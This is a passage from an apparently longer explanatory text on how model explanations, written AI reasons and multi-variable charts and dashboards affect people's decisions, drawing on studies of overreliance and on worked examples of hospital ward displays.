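The reasons can also look tidy when the model is wrong, because the shares add up to 20 points whether or not 25% is the correct risk. Suppose a nurse took the patient off oxygen two hours ago and forgot to update the record. The display still gives oxygen 12 points, but the nurse can see that this reason is out of date and that the prediction should be closer to 11%. If the model overstates the risk for everyone at this hospital, however, the nurse can't tell from the list. Finding that error requires a calibration check against past cases.

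People who build models make these mistakes too. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about two popular explanation tools, one based on Shapley's method. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Frontline staff, who usually have less training in statistics and less time, are unlikely to do better without help.

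Two attribution methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction, as they did on the ward prototype that Rahman and colleagues showed to intensive-care staff. The staff were not very worried by this as long as the alert was accurate. But the interviewers showed them only accurate alerts, and a nurse on a real ward does not know in advance which alerts are accurate. If the listed reasons leave out the vital sign that looks most worrying at the bedside, the nurse might dismiss a true alert.

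### The apartment-price experiments

Another approach is to use a model simple enough for people to see exactly how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four online experiments with 3,800 people.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. The model used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw how it calculated a price, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its inputs and prediction. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The team designed the models to give the same predictions for all but one of the test apartments, so differences between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

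In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. A comparison group had no model. People who saw the workings of the two-input model were much better at guessing its predictions. The best group's average error was $129,000 smaller than the worst group's. But they did not follow the model significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

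The last two apartments were unusual. One, which the team had invented, had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1.05 million in total, and its estimate of $1.5 million was almost certainly far too high. People who saw the workings could have worked out what had gone wrong, but they stayed closer to the model's price than people who did not see them. Those who saw the workings of the two-input model gave an average price of $1.48 million.

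The other unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the model's workings made people's estimates of the apartment's price less accurate, and people with no model did better than people who had one. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to match typical US prices, closely reproduced the main results.

The harm did not appear in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments themselves before they saw the model, and then revised their estimates. The team suggested two reasons. People may have noticed the odd layouts while making their own estimates. The screen also showed them those estimates. In the earlier experiments it had shown their guesses about the model instead, and seeing those guesses may have pulled their answers toward the model's mistake.

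The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and used only the two-input model. Half the participants saw a red message if an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's workings were again worse at correcting its mistakes, so the guessing step cannot have been the only cause. With the message, people corrected the mistakes more, and seeing the workings no longer made a significant difference.

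These results suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The group that saw all eight workings was also the worst at guessing the model's predictions. Distraction is a likely explanation, but the experiments did not test it directly because the team did not record where people looked. The effect on ordinary apartments was small. In the first experiment, the average price errors of the best and worst groups differed by only about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price.

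The participants were not property experts, and they saw how the model worked in general instead of a list of reasons for each case. Nurses know much more about patients than the participants knew about apartments, and may notice an odd case more easily. Still, the warning message is worth trying on a ward, because software can detect an unusual combination of readings without knowing the right answer. The researchers chose apartments that the model overpriced, but a hospital's warning would also appear for many unusual patients whose scores were correct. Sick patients often have unusual readings, so the hospital should count how many warnings the software would produce before adding them.

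### What clinicians like and what helps them

Few studies have tested explanations on clinicians doing clinical work. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten UK clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images unaided, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data.

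The model's estimates cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanations brought it down to 14.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. But everyone did the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Individual clinicians also differed widely from the average. When the explanations appeared, one clinician went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to agreeing on 98%, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became more accurate and others less. Those who later said the explanations had helped them were more likely to have improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Nicolson and colleagues also cite a study of prescribing in which doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness were unrelated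 to how much it influenced them. A hospital therefore cannot rely on asking staff whether the reasons help.

With the explanations, the clinicians became slightly more confident but did not trust the model more. By the end, they were less comfortable with the idea of using such software in their own practice than at the start. Yet the model alone had an average error of only 9.4 days, so they would have done better by copying it. Sonographers normally take measurements rather than estimate age by eye, so this is a poor test of how experts respond to advice on a familiar task.

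Brown and colleagues instead asked which kind of explanation clinicians prefer. They showed 39 nurses and doctors five realistic but artificial patients, all at high risk. For each patient, the clinicians saw attributions, counterfactuals and rules. A rule lists conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same even if the other inputs change. For one patient, the conditions were a raised lactate level, extra oxygen, fast breathing and a fast pulse.

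Attributions did best on every measure. Clinicians rated how much each kind of explanation increased their trust in the model on a scale from −2 to +2, and attributions averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. Attributions also led clinicians to make the most changes to their own lists of the five most important signs, though the average was less than one change per explanation. Thirty of the 39 clinicians wanted to see only the top few reasons, and 18 wanted more than one kind of explanation together. Doctors rated explanations as more important after seeing them, but nurses' ratings did not change.

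Brown and colleagues recommend that hospitals prioritize attributions. Their results support this if the aim is to give clinicians something they like and can understand. But the study did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and since every patient was at high risk, extra trust in the model could do no harm. A trial that included false alerts might have ranked the three kinds differently.

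People don't always perform best with the explanations they prefer. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested explanations of predictions about business processes. Users found rules the most satisfying and the easiest to understand, but counterfactuals improved their performance more.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people planning nurses' shifts welcomed explanations of the software's advice, but the explanations did not significantly change how much of the advice they accepted or make them more confident. Eye tracking showed that the planners looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, where they would have found a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could only infer this kind of distraction.

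Staff may still have good reason to want explanations. Six of the 14 clinicians Rahman and colleagues interviewed linked the need for explanations to how complex the patient's condition or the decision was. Two said that junior staff need explanations most because they are still learning. Junior staff may also be the least able to recognise a bad explanation, so a hospital should test explanations on them separately.

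### Reasons in full sentences

A language model can write its reasons as a paragraph, which is easier to read than a list of numbers. But the model generates this explanation as more text, so the explanation may have no connection to how the model reached its recommendation. A Shapley calculation at least measures how the prediction changes with each input.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested the effect of written reasons in a real competition for health projects, run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 applications should go forward. They worked without AI, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons for it. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these three conditions.

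Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an application than screeners without it. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds, giving written reasons made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the recommendation. When the grounds were a matter of judgment, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. The results were similar for experts and non-experts.

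The team's later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), examines the quality of the decisions. Both groups with AI made better decisions than people screening alone, but the group given written reasons did no better than the group given only the recommendation. There was also some evidence that the reasons led screeners to reject more of the unconventional applications with high potential.

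*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer analysis in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The reasons led screeners to reject more applications that an independent expert panel would have put through. The two analyses differ on whether recommendations with reasons were better than no AI, but in both, adding reasons did not improve on a plain recommendation. Both use experts' opinions to measure quality, because nobody yet knows which projects will succeed.

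Making explanations more persuasive does not seem to improve decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by written explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations made people rely somewhat more on the predictions but had no substantial effect on accuracy at any level of persuasiveness.

A plain probability might be a better choice than an explanation. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave the probability that its answer was right. However, the differences among the four kinds of support in the study narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the team's revised paper concludes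 that no single kind works for every task.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the risk of accepting it unchecked. On this view, an explanation helps people catch the AI's mistakes only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

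Suppose software recommends a repair to a pump technician, and 20% of its recommendations are wrong. If each mistake wastes 20 minutes, accepting every recommendation wastes an average of 4 minutes per case. Working out the fault alone takes 8 minutes and checking the recommendation takes 6, so a technician who wants to save time will accept it. An explanation that takes 6 minutes to check doesn't change that. If an explanation cuts the check to 1 minute, checking becomes the best choice, assuming that it catches every mistake. Even the 6-minute check is worth doing if each mistake wastes an hour, because accepting every recommendation then wastes an average of 12 minutes per case.

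In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation was nearly as much work as doing the original task. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of reading questions, where following the AI's written explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage. Similarly, someone who cannot guess the calories in a meal from a photograph gains little from a list of guesses for each ingredient.

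The team tested the argument in five studies, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with explanations as without them. On harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers with explanations, especially when the explanations were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right. In the last study, participants put a higher cash value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

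This argument fits the screening experiment fairly well. Written reasons did not increase agreement on factual criteria, which a screener can check against the application. They did increase agreement on how promising a project is, which a screener cannot check quickly. Screeners who clicked more while looking at a factual reason for rejection overrode the AI more often, especially when they were shown written reasons. However, they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

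Expertise should also make checking easier. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts deferred to AI on skin-cancer diagnosis even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its mistakes. But the experts in the screening experiment followed written reasons as much as everyone else, perhaps because expertise is less useful when there is no clear right answer.

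Anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by following it to see whether it reaches the exit, but a nurse cannot check at 2 p.m. whether a patient will deteriorate by midnight. The nurse can, however, check the readings behind the score. If the display gives "breathing rate 32 at 13:40" as a reason, the nurse can count the patient's breaths for one minute. If it gives "breathing rate: +9", the nurse cannot tell whether 9 is the right number of points. The reasons most likely to help on a ward are therefore those that refer to something staff can quickly see, measure or look up.

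### More agreement or better judgment

Explanations often make people follow a model more, whether it is right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which this happened, on tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant choices in which explanations of wrong recommendations made clinicians' decisions worse. Following a model more helps only when the model is right, so the overall effect of such explanations depends on how often it is right.

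Suppose staff make 100 yes-or-no decisions with a model that is right 80 times. Without reasons, they follow 70% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. With persuasive reasons, they follow 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. With reasons that are easy to check, they follow 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
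|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 56 | 8 | 64 |
| Persuasive reasons | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Checkable reasons | 64 | 14 | 78 |
| Always following the model | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Persuasive reasons raise the number of correct decisions from 64 to 76, even though staff catch only half as many of the model's mistakes. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would see almost no difference between the two kinds of reasons. Telling staff to follow the model every time would give a better result than either kind, without the need to show any reasons.

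Suppose the model is right only 40 times in 100, and staff follow right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. Persuasive reasons lower the number of correct decisions from 52 to 48, while checkable reasons raise it to 74. The model might do this badly on a new group of patients, or after a change in how the hospital records its data. The hospital then needs staff to notice the model's mistakes, and persuasive reasons make them less likely to notice.

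The pattern is common but does not appear in every study. In the apartment experiments, showing the model's workings made people worse at correcting its mistakes, without the benefit of making them follow it more on ordinary cases. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, attributions may have made users agree less with a low-accuracy model, which is the desired effect. Explanations of the harder mazes also reduced overreliance.

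Because the effects of explanations vary so much, their average over many studies should be close to zero, and that is roughly what the largest review found. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. The review compared experiments that differed in many other ways, so it could have missed a benefit limited to explanations that are easy to check.

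### Choosing reasons for a ward display

A ward that shows reasons should give each one with its recorded value and the time of the reading, so that staff can spot an error or repeat the measurement. A heading such as "Readings that raised this score" is safer than "Why this patient is at risk" because it doesn't suggest a cause. If a reason is a treatment, such as oxygen, the display should mark it as one. Nurses have little use for the exact number of points, which they cannot check and could mistake for something else.

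The ward should then compare the display with the score alone, and record separately how often nurses follow right advice and reject wrong advice. To reliably detect a rise from 40% to 70% in the share of mistakes that nurses catch, each group needs about 40 wrong recommendations. If 20% of the model's recommendations are wrong, that means about 200 cases per group, and more if the same few nurses judge most of them.

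## Reading charts and dashboards with many variables

Many displays show charts of the underlying readings beside the score, such as a patient's pulse over 24 hours or the energy use of every machine in a factory. A chart can reveal a pattern that staff would miss in a list of numbers. But they have to interpret the chart, which gets harder with each added variable. What the reader wants to know determines whether a chart, a table or a plain answer in words helps most.

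### How people read a chart

In 1990, the psychologist Steven Pinker proposed a theory of how people understand graphs. In this theory, readers compare the marks on the page, such as a rising line, with a graph schema, which is their memory of how that kind of chart works. Someone with a schema for line charts knows, for example, that height stands for an amount and that time usually runs from left to right. If the comparison does not answer a reader's question, the reader searches the chart again or infers the answer from what they have already read. *Graph schema and best graph type to compare discrete groups* describes how such theories place part of this work in short-term memory, which can hold only a little at once.

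Shah and Hoeffner's *Review of Graph Comprehension Research* (2002) divides the process slightly differently. Readers notice the visual features, work out what relationship they show, and connect that relationship to the things named in the labels. Carpenter and Shah (1998) tracked people's eyes as they read line graphs and found that they looked back and forth between the lines and the labels many times, and more often when the lines showed more distinct relationships.

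Suppose a nurse wants to use a chart to see whether a patient's blood pressure fell as their pulse rose. The nurse has to find the two lines, use the legend and scales to read them, and relate their shapes to the question. The nurse also has to remember when the pulse began to rise while looking for the same time on the blood-pressure line. Extra variables can make each of these steps harder.

When a chart shows more variables, readers take longer to find the right marks because there are more of them and they overlap. Two lines make one pair to compare, and eight lines make 28. Zacks and Franconeri (2020) explain in *Designing Graphs for Decision-Makers* that people compare values within a chart slowly and with effort, moving their attention from one part to another.

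A chart gets harder to decode with each added line, because each line needs its own colour and sometimes its own scale. Zacks and Franconeri give the example of a US government graph on climate legislation that forces readers to keep looking back at a colour legend. Designers can avoid this by writing each name next to its line. For charts that need a legend, Lewandowsky recommends in *From Playfair to MATLAB* that the entries be listed in the order the data appear in the graph.

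Readers make mistakes relating a chart's marks to their question when the chart does not work the way they expect. *Decision making with visualizations* describes a graph on which a species seems to decline after a predator arrives. The vertical axis has its higher values at the bottom, so the population actually rose. A ward chart can cause similar confusion without any design mistake, because a rising line is usually a bad sign for pulse but often a good one for blood pressure. According to *Misleading graphs in context*, eye-tracking studies have found that less skilled readers rely too much on a graph's shape, while skilled readers spend more time on its scales and labels.

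People also forget what they have just read. *The Pictorial–Semantic–Task Framework for Understanding Graph Comprehension* (Tsai, Hahn and Siegler, 2026) describes experiments in which children and adults in the US and China saw a graph for 15 seconds and then judged whether a second graph gave the same information. Every group was more than 85% accurate when the graphs differed in shape. When the first graph was no longer on the screen and only the labels or scales had changed, adults were right 54% to 61% of the time. People did better with both graphs in view.

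A nurse who clicks from one patient's chart to the next could remember the shape of the first line and miss that the second chart has a different scale. Using the same scales for every patient removes that risk, but it can make small changes that matter for a particular patient harder to see.

### Tables for values, graphs for patterns

In 1991, the information-systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve problems best when the format of the information matches the thinking the task requires. Tables suit looking up exact values, while graphs suit comparing patterns because the reader can see how values relate without doing arithmetic.

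A reader who gets a chart when a table would suit the task better, or a table when a chart would, has to convert one into the other. On the early warning score NEWS2, a temperature of 38.0°C earns no points and 38.1°C earns one. A nurse can read that difference from a table but probably not from a line on a small chart. If the table lists 24 hourly temperatures, though, the nurse has to picture the line to see whether the fever is coming down.

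Tsai and colleagues report that people compare individual values most accurately with bar charts, follow trends best with line graphs, and judge shares of a whole more easily with pie charts. Line graphs can mislead when the items have no natural order, because a line joining separate machines or patients suggests a progression from one to the next.

Bars do not completely prevent this mistake. In another experiment that Tsai and colleagues describe, adults predicted the next value on graphs whose categories had no order. The best guess was the average of the values shown, but people tended to continue the visible trend. Graduate students did the same until the researchers told them to use the average. Similarly, a manager looking at bars for ten machines, sorted from fewest faults to most, could expect an eleventh machine to be the worst.

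### Five patients shown three ways

Suppose a nurse is looking after five patients and has four readings for each. The number in brackets is the reading's position on a scale from 0 to 100, which the two charts below use. That scale covers 10 to 30 for breaths, 50 to 150 for pulse, 80 to 180 for blood pressure, and 36°C to 40°C for temperature.

| Bed | Breaths per minute | Pulse | Systolic blood pressure | Temperature |
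|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 (30) | 70 (20) | 130 (50) | 36.8°C (20) |
| 2 | 26 (80) | 120 (70) | 90 (10) | 38.8°C (70) |
| 3 | 20 (50) | 100 (50) | 170 (90) | 38.0°C (50) |
| 4 | 14 (20) | 90 (40) | 100 (20) | 36.4°C (10) |
| 5 | 22 (60) | 90 (40) | 140 (60) | 37.2°C (30) |

The table is the quickest way to find one value, such as the blood pressure in bed 4, or to check a reading against a cut-off. Finding the patient with the most worrying combination of readings is slow, because the nurse has to compare 20 numbers with four different normal ranges. A nurse who scans one column at a time might notice the fever in bed 2 and overlook the low blood pressure in bed 4.

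A parallel coordinates plot has one vertical axis for each reading, side by side, and each patient is a line that crosses all four. The nurse can quickly see whose line differs from the rest. Bed 2's line starts near the top, drops almost to the bottom at blood pressure, and climbs again at temperature. With more than five patients, the nurse can also easily see whether two neighbouring readings tend to rise together.

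This plot looks like an ordinary line chart, so a nurse might read the drop as a change over time and think the patient's blood pressure has just collapsed. The nurse can also confuse lines where they meet. Beds 4 and 5 both have a pulse of 90, so their lines touch there. Bed 5's line comes down from 60 and goes back up to 60, while bed 4's rises from 20 and returns to 20. But people tend to see a line as continuing in the same direction, so the nurse may see one line falling from 60 to 20, which would mean a patient who is breathing fast and has low blood pressure. Only bed 2 fits that description, and its line is elsewhere. Giving each line its own colour would help the nurse tell five lines apart, but not thirty.

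The order of the axes also matters, because the reader can directly compare two readings only if their axes are adjacent. Four readings make six pairs, of which three are adjacent. With ten readings, only 9 of the 45 pairs are adjacent.

A radar chart arranges its axes as spokes around a centre and joins each patient's readings into a closed shape. With one small chart per patient, a nurse can quickly see which patients have similar profiles. But people may wrongly take a larger shape to mean a sicker patient.

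With four evenly spaced spokes, the area is half the product of two sums, one for each pair of opposite spokes. If breaths are opposite blood pressure and pulse is opposite temperature, bed 2's area is ½ × (80 + 10) × (70 + 70) = 6,300, and bed 3's is ½ × (50 + 90) × (50 + 50) = 7,000.

| | Bed 2 | Bed 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 points for these four readings | 9 | 1 |
| Area of the shape | 6,300 | 7,000 |
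| Area with the blood-pressure spoke reversed | 11,900 | 3,000 |

The patient in much greater danger has the smaller shape because low blood pressure pulls one corner towards the centre. Reversing the blood pressure spoke fixes the comparison between these two patients, but dangerously high blood pressure would then make a shape smaller.

The order of the spokes on a radar chart changes the area of the shape. If a patient has two values of 80 and two of 20, the area is 5,000 when the high values are next to each other and 3,200 when they are opposite. Doubling all four values quadruples the area, so the chart also exaggerates differences between patients.

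### Which charts people recognise

Staff who have never seen a parallel coordinates plot have no mental template for reading it. In *Exposure to Common Data Visualization Types Among the U.S. Adult Population*, Rice, du Toit and colleagues (2026) asked 1,168 US adults in October 2024 whether they had seen each of 16 kinds of chart. More than 85% had seen bar, pie, line and grouped bar charts. Fewer than half had seen heat maps, bubble charts, box plots, barbell charts (which join two values with a line) or dot plots with error bars. The survey did not include radar charts or parallel coordinates plots.

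The typical survey respondent had seen 10 of the 16 chart types. Only 42.5% had seen a dot plot with error bars, so many people may not recognise this standard way to show uncertainty. After accounting for other characteristics, the share of chart types seen was 28 percentage points higher among people with postgraduate education than among people who had not finished high school. It was 22 points lower among people aged 60 and over than among those under 30.

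People can see a type of chart without being able to read it, so the share who understand each type may well be lower than the share who have seen it. Hospital staff also differ from the general public, since many nurses work with line charts every day. A hospital could ask its own staff the survey's question in a few minutes before choosing a format.

In *Eye of the Beholder*, Ellemose and Elmqvist (2025) asked 318 people to rate their first impressions of how complex charts looked, on a scale from 1 to 10, using 640 charts from the internet. Pie charts averaged 2.2, bar charts 3.4, line charts 4.4 and scatterplots 6.4. Parallel coordinates had the highest average, which Ellemose and Elmqvist attribute to how little these plots resemble familiar charts.

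Complexity ratings for different bar charts ranged from 1 to 10, so familiarity does not fully explain them. In a statistical model of the ratings, a good legend or description lowered a chart's score by about 0.9 points, while three-dimensional effects raised it by 1.2 and putting more than one scale on an axis raised it by 1.1. The model accounted for about half of the variation in ratings. Because the study measured only impressions, it cannot show whether people misread the charts they rated as complex.

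### What literacy tests measure

A hospital could test how well its staff read charts, using one of several existing tests of visualization literacy, the skill of reading charts and drawing correct conclusions from them. *The State of the Art in Visualization Literacy* (Varona, Bonilla and colleagues, 2025) reviews 374 papers and divides the skill into four areas: reading charts, making them, criticising them, and connecting them to a wider context. It finds that researchers have studied reading thoroughly but criticism less. Nurses and caseworkers rarely need to make charts, but they do need to notice misleading ones and to relate what a chart shows to the person in front of them.

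A test of basic chart reading may be a poor guide to whether someone will understand a chart's message. In *Do Visualization Literacy Assessment Tests Account for High-Level Visualization Comprehension?*, Ambati, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people the Mini-VLAT, a timed test of 12 questions such as finding a value or the highest point. Each participant also wrote down what they understood from 16 charts, mostly from news outlets and government sources. Two researchers compared each answer with the designer's intended message, which they took from the original article or source.

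Test scores were not significantly related to how well people's answers matched the message (p = 0.58). Among people with low scores, 33% of answers matched it completely, compared with 20% for medium scores and 24% for high scores. Including answers that captured only the general idea raises these figures to 76%, 69% and 77%.

The study does not rule out a relationship. The groups were uneven in size, and the time limit may have lowered the scores of careful readers. The researchers also removed slanted titles from the charts, which may have made some of the intended messages hard to recover. If a reader noticed something true and important that the designer had not meant to emphasise, the researchers would count it as a poor match.

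Even so, some participants consistently gave better-matching answers than others, and the test did not identify them. Knowledge of the subject may partly explain the difference. One participant, who scored 7 out of 12, could not follow a chart because they did not know what "banking penetration" meant. A nurse with an average test score may understand a chart of vital signs better than a statistician. Testing staff with their ward's own charts and the questions they need to answer would be more informative.

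### A dashboard compared with a chatbot

Some companies now let staff ask for information in ordinary language instead of searching through charts. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, tested this with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. They assigned 70 to a dashboard of charts and filters and 64 to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, keeping the groups similar in data literacy and familiarity with each kind of tool. Both tools used the same year of invented data for one factory.

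The managers did three tasks, always in the same order. The easiest was to find the day in May when the factory consumed the most. The second was to choose the cutting machine that would benefit most from switching itself off when idle, and to name a runner-up. The hardest was to send a maintenance crew, a process crew and a quality crew to three machines from different families. It involved 16 pieces of information, compared with three for the easiest.

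| | Easiest task | Middle task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, chatbot | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| Average accuracy, dashboard | 86% | 83% | 50% |
| Average time, chatbot | 81 seconds | 209 seconds | 380 seconds |
| Average time, dashboard | 118 seconds | 181 seconds | 339 seconds |

Answers could earn partial credit, so 47% is the average score, not the share of managers who answered correctly. On the easiest task, the chatbot group's average was 7.7 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.4). The results support a modest advantage, although the evidence is borderline if one allows for testing three tasks, and the paper's discussion calls the difference unreliable. On the hardest task, the dashboard group's average was 3.2 points higher, which could easily be chance. The chatbot's advantage over the dashboard shrank significantly between the easiest task and the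 hardest.

The pattern for time was similar. The chatbot group was clearly faster on the easiest task and somewhat slower on the other two, but neither slowdown was statistically significant.

After each task, the managers rated their mental workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers factors such as effort, time pressure and frustration. The chatbot group reported a lower workload on all three tasks, by about 20 points on a 100-point scale for the easiest task and about 11 for the hardest. On the hardest task, however, the chatbot group was no faster and made no better decisions.

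Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chatbot saves people the effort of finding information. A manager can ask which day in May had the highest value without learning how the dashboard works. Of the 64 chatbot users, 29 saved themselves some rephrasing by pasting in all or part of at least one task. They finished about a minute faster per task on average than the others, but they chose to paste, so other differences between the groups could explain why they were faster.

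To choose three machines, the managers had to compare many values, return to earlier answers and check whether the choices fitted together. A dashboard can keep the values in view, while answers in a chat move up the screen. Cognitive fit theory offers a related explanation. In 2007, Vessey argued that as a task with many exact values gets harder, people may cope by judging patterns instead, which is easier with a chart. The experiment did not test either explanation directly.

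The team had expected the dashboard to cause more trouble for managers with low data literacy, but found no reliable evidence of this. The differences in workload and time between the tools did not clearly depend on data literacy. Among managers with the lowest data literacy, the chatbot group scored 12 points higher on accuracy than the dashboard group, but the planned comparison between low and high data literacy was not significant. The managers rated their own data literacy, which people often judge poorly, so a chart-reading test might have given a clearer answer.

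The managers were more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard if they could check the information with another analytical tool, but they were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's. The managers reported what they would do, and the experiment did not record whether anyone followed a wrong answer.

The fixed order of the tasks makes it hard to separate a task's difficulty from the effects of practice or tiredness. The last two tasks also had no single right answer. The team marked them with formulas that gave each factor a weight, so a manager with a good reason to choose a different machine would have lost marks. None of the participants had used this dashboard before, whereas a plant manager who opens the same one every morning already knows where to look. One author has a senior role at Zerynth, whose analytics platform influenced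 the dashboard's design.

### A report that made assessments feel easier

A study of staff at NHS Talking Therapies, which treats anxiety and depression in England, found a similar reduction in workload but did not measure the quality of their decisions. Some patients refer themselves through Limbic Access, a chatbot that asks about their symptoms and sends the clinician a report before the first appointment. The report includes the patient's risk level, questionnaire scores and a model's predictions of their most likely problems.

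For *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 131 clinicians who had recently assessed patients both with and without these reports. On a scale from 0 to 6, the clinicians rated their mental workload at 3.5 with a report and 3.9 without one. They rated their wellbeing at 4.7 with a report and 3.8 without one.

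The study measured "task performance" by asking clinicians how easy they found tasks such as identifying a diagnosis, and the score rose from 4.0 to 4.6. The biggest improvements were in feeling prepared and finishing the appointment on time. The clinicians did not feel significantly more successful. The study did not check whether their diagnoses were more accurate or patients received more suitable treatment.

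Even the difference in workload may not be due to the AI. Patients were not randomly assigned to the chatbot, so those who used it may have had simpler problems or been better at describing them. Other referrals often came with only brief notes, so the chatbot's report gave clinicians facts they would otherwise have had to ask for. An ordinary online form with the same questionnaires might have had much of the effect. The clinicians also answered from memory, and several of the researchers work for Limbic, which sells the tool.

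Reducing workload is worthwhile in itself in a service where many staff burn out, but it does not show that decisions are better. A clinician who accepts the suggested diagnosis without asking further questions will also find the appointment easier, whether the suggestion is right or wrong. To find out whether decisions have improved, the service would need to compare the diagnoses with an independent assessor's, ideally after randomly choosing which clinicians see the model's suggestions.

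### Designs that leave less to work out

One way to make a complicated display easier to read is to give each common question its own view, so that no view has to show all 20 numbers. A nurse deciding whom to see first needs a sorted list. Finding out what is wrong in bed 2 requires that patient's four readings beside their normal ranges, and seeing whether the patient is getting worse requires a line chart of those readings over time.

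When information is split into several views, people forget labels and scales as they switch between them, so views that staff use together should be side by side, with matching scales. This can look busy. In the ratings that Ellemose and Elmqvist collected, charts made up of many small panels scored about 1.5 points higher for complexity, other things being equal. Staff may still read them more accurately than a single crowded chart, so a designer should test how accurately staff read the charts before relying on their first impressions.

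Another approach is to leave details out of the main view until someone asks for them. In 1996, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman summed this up as "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". A ward dashboard could show a short list of patients and open the full set of readings when a nurse taps a name. But staff may never tap, just as most recruiters did not open the link to an applicant's interview, so the first view has to include anything that could change the decision, such as the low blood pressure in bed 4.

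Figliè and colleagues suggest combining a chatbot with a dashboard. The chatbot would answer a manager's question and open the chart behind the answer, so the manager could check the answer and compare machines. They did not test this, and they warn that moving between the chatbot and the dashboard could create extra work.

Another solution, used in industrial control rooms, is to arrange readings so that an abnormal state looks different at a glance. An old method is to turn a row of dials so that every needle points the same way when the plant is running normally. An operator can then spot a needle that is out of line without reading any numbers. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, engineers developed displays that plotted several key readings on spokes, scaled so that normal operation formed a regular polygon and a fault distorted it. Different faults could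 produce different shapes, which operators could learn to recognise.

The same scaling would fix the worst problem with the radar chart of the five patients. If each reading's normal value were the same distance from the centre, with higher readings further out and lower ones further in, a patient with normal readings would appear as a square. The nurse would then look for distorted shapes rather than large ones. Bed 2 would have three corners stretched outwards and one pulled in, and bed 3 would bulge most at blood pressure.

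Combining readings into one shape helps most when a nurse needs to consider them together, but it makes a single exact value harder to read. A simpler display gives each reading its own horizontal strip, with the normal ranges lined up in the middle and the patient's value marked by a dot and a number. Dots outside the normal range stand out, and the order of the strips does not change how large a problem looks.

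Patients are less predictable than power plants, though. Someone with long-term lung disease may always have low oxygen levels, so a display based on the average patient would look abnormal all day, and the nurse might learn to ignore it. Using the patient's own usual readings would help, but if the hospital calculates these from recent days, a slow decline could come to look normal.

A hospital can compare displays cheaply by showing nurses past cases and asking the questions they face on a shift, such as which of five patients to see first. It should record whether each answer is right, how long it takes, and how hard the task felt. It would need about 200 answers for each display to reliably detect an improvement from 80% to 90% correct.

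## Deciding whether to follow the model, override it or ask again

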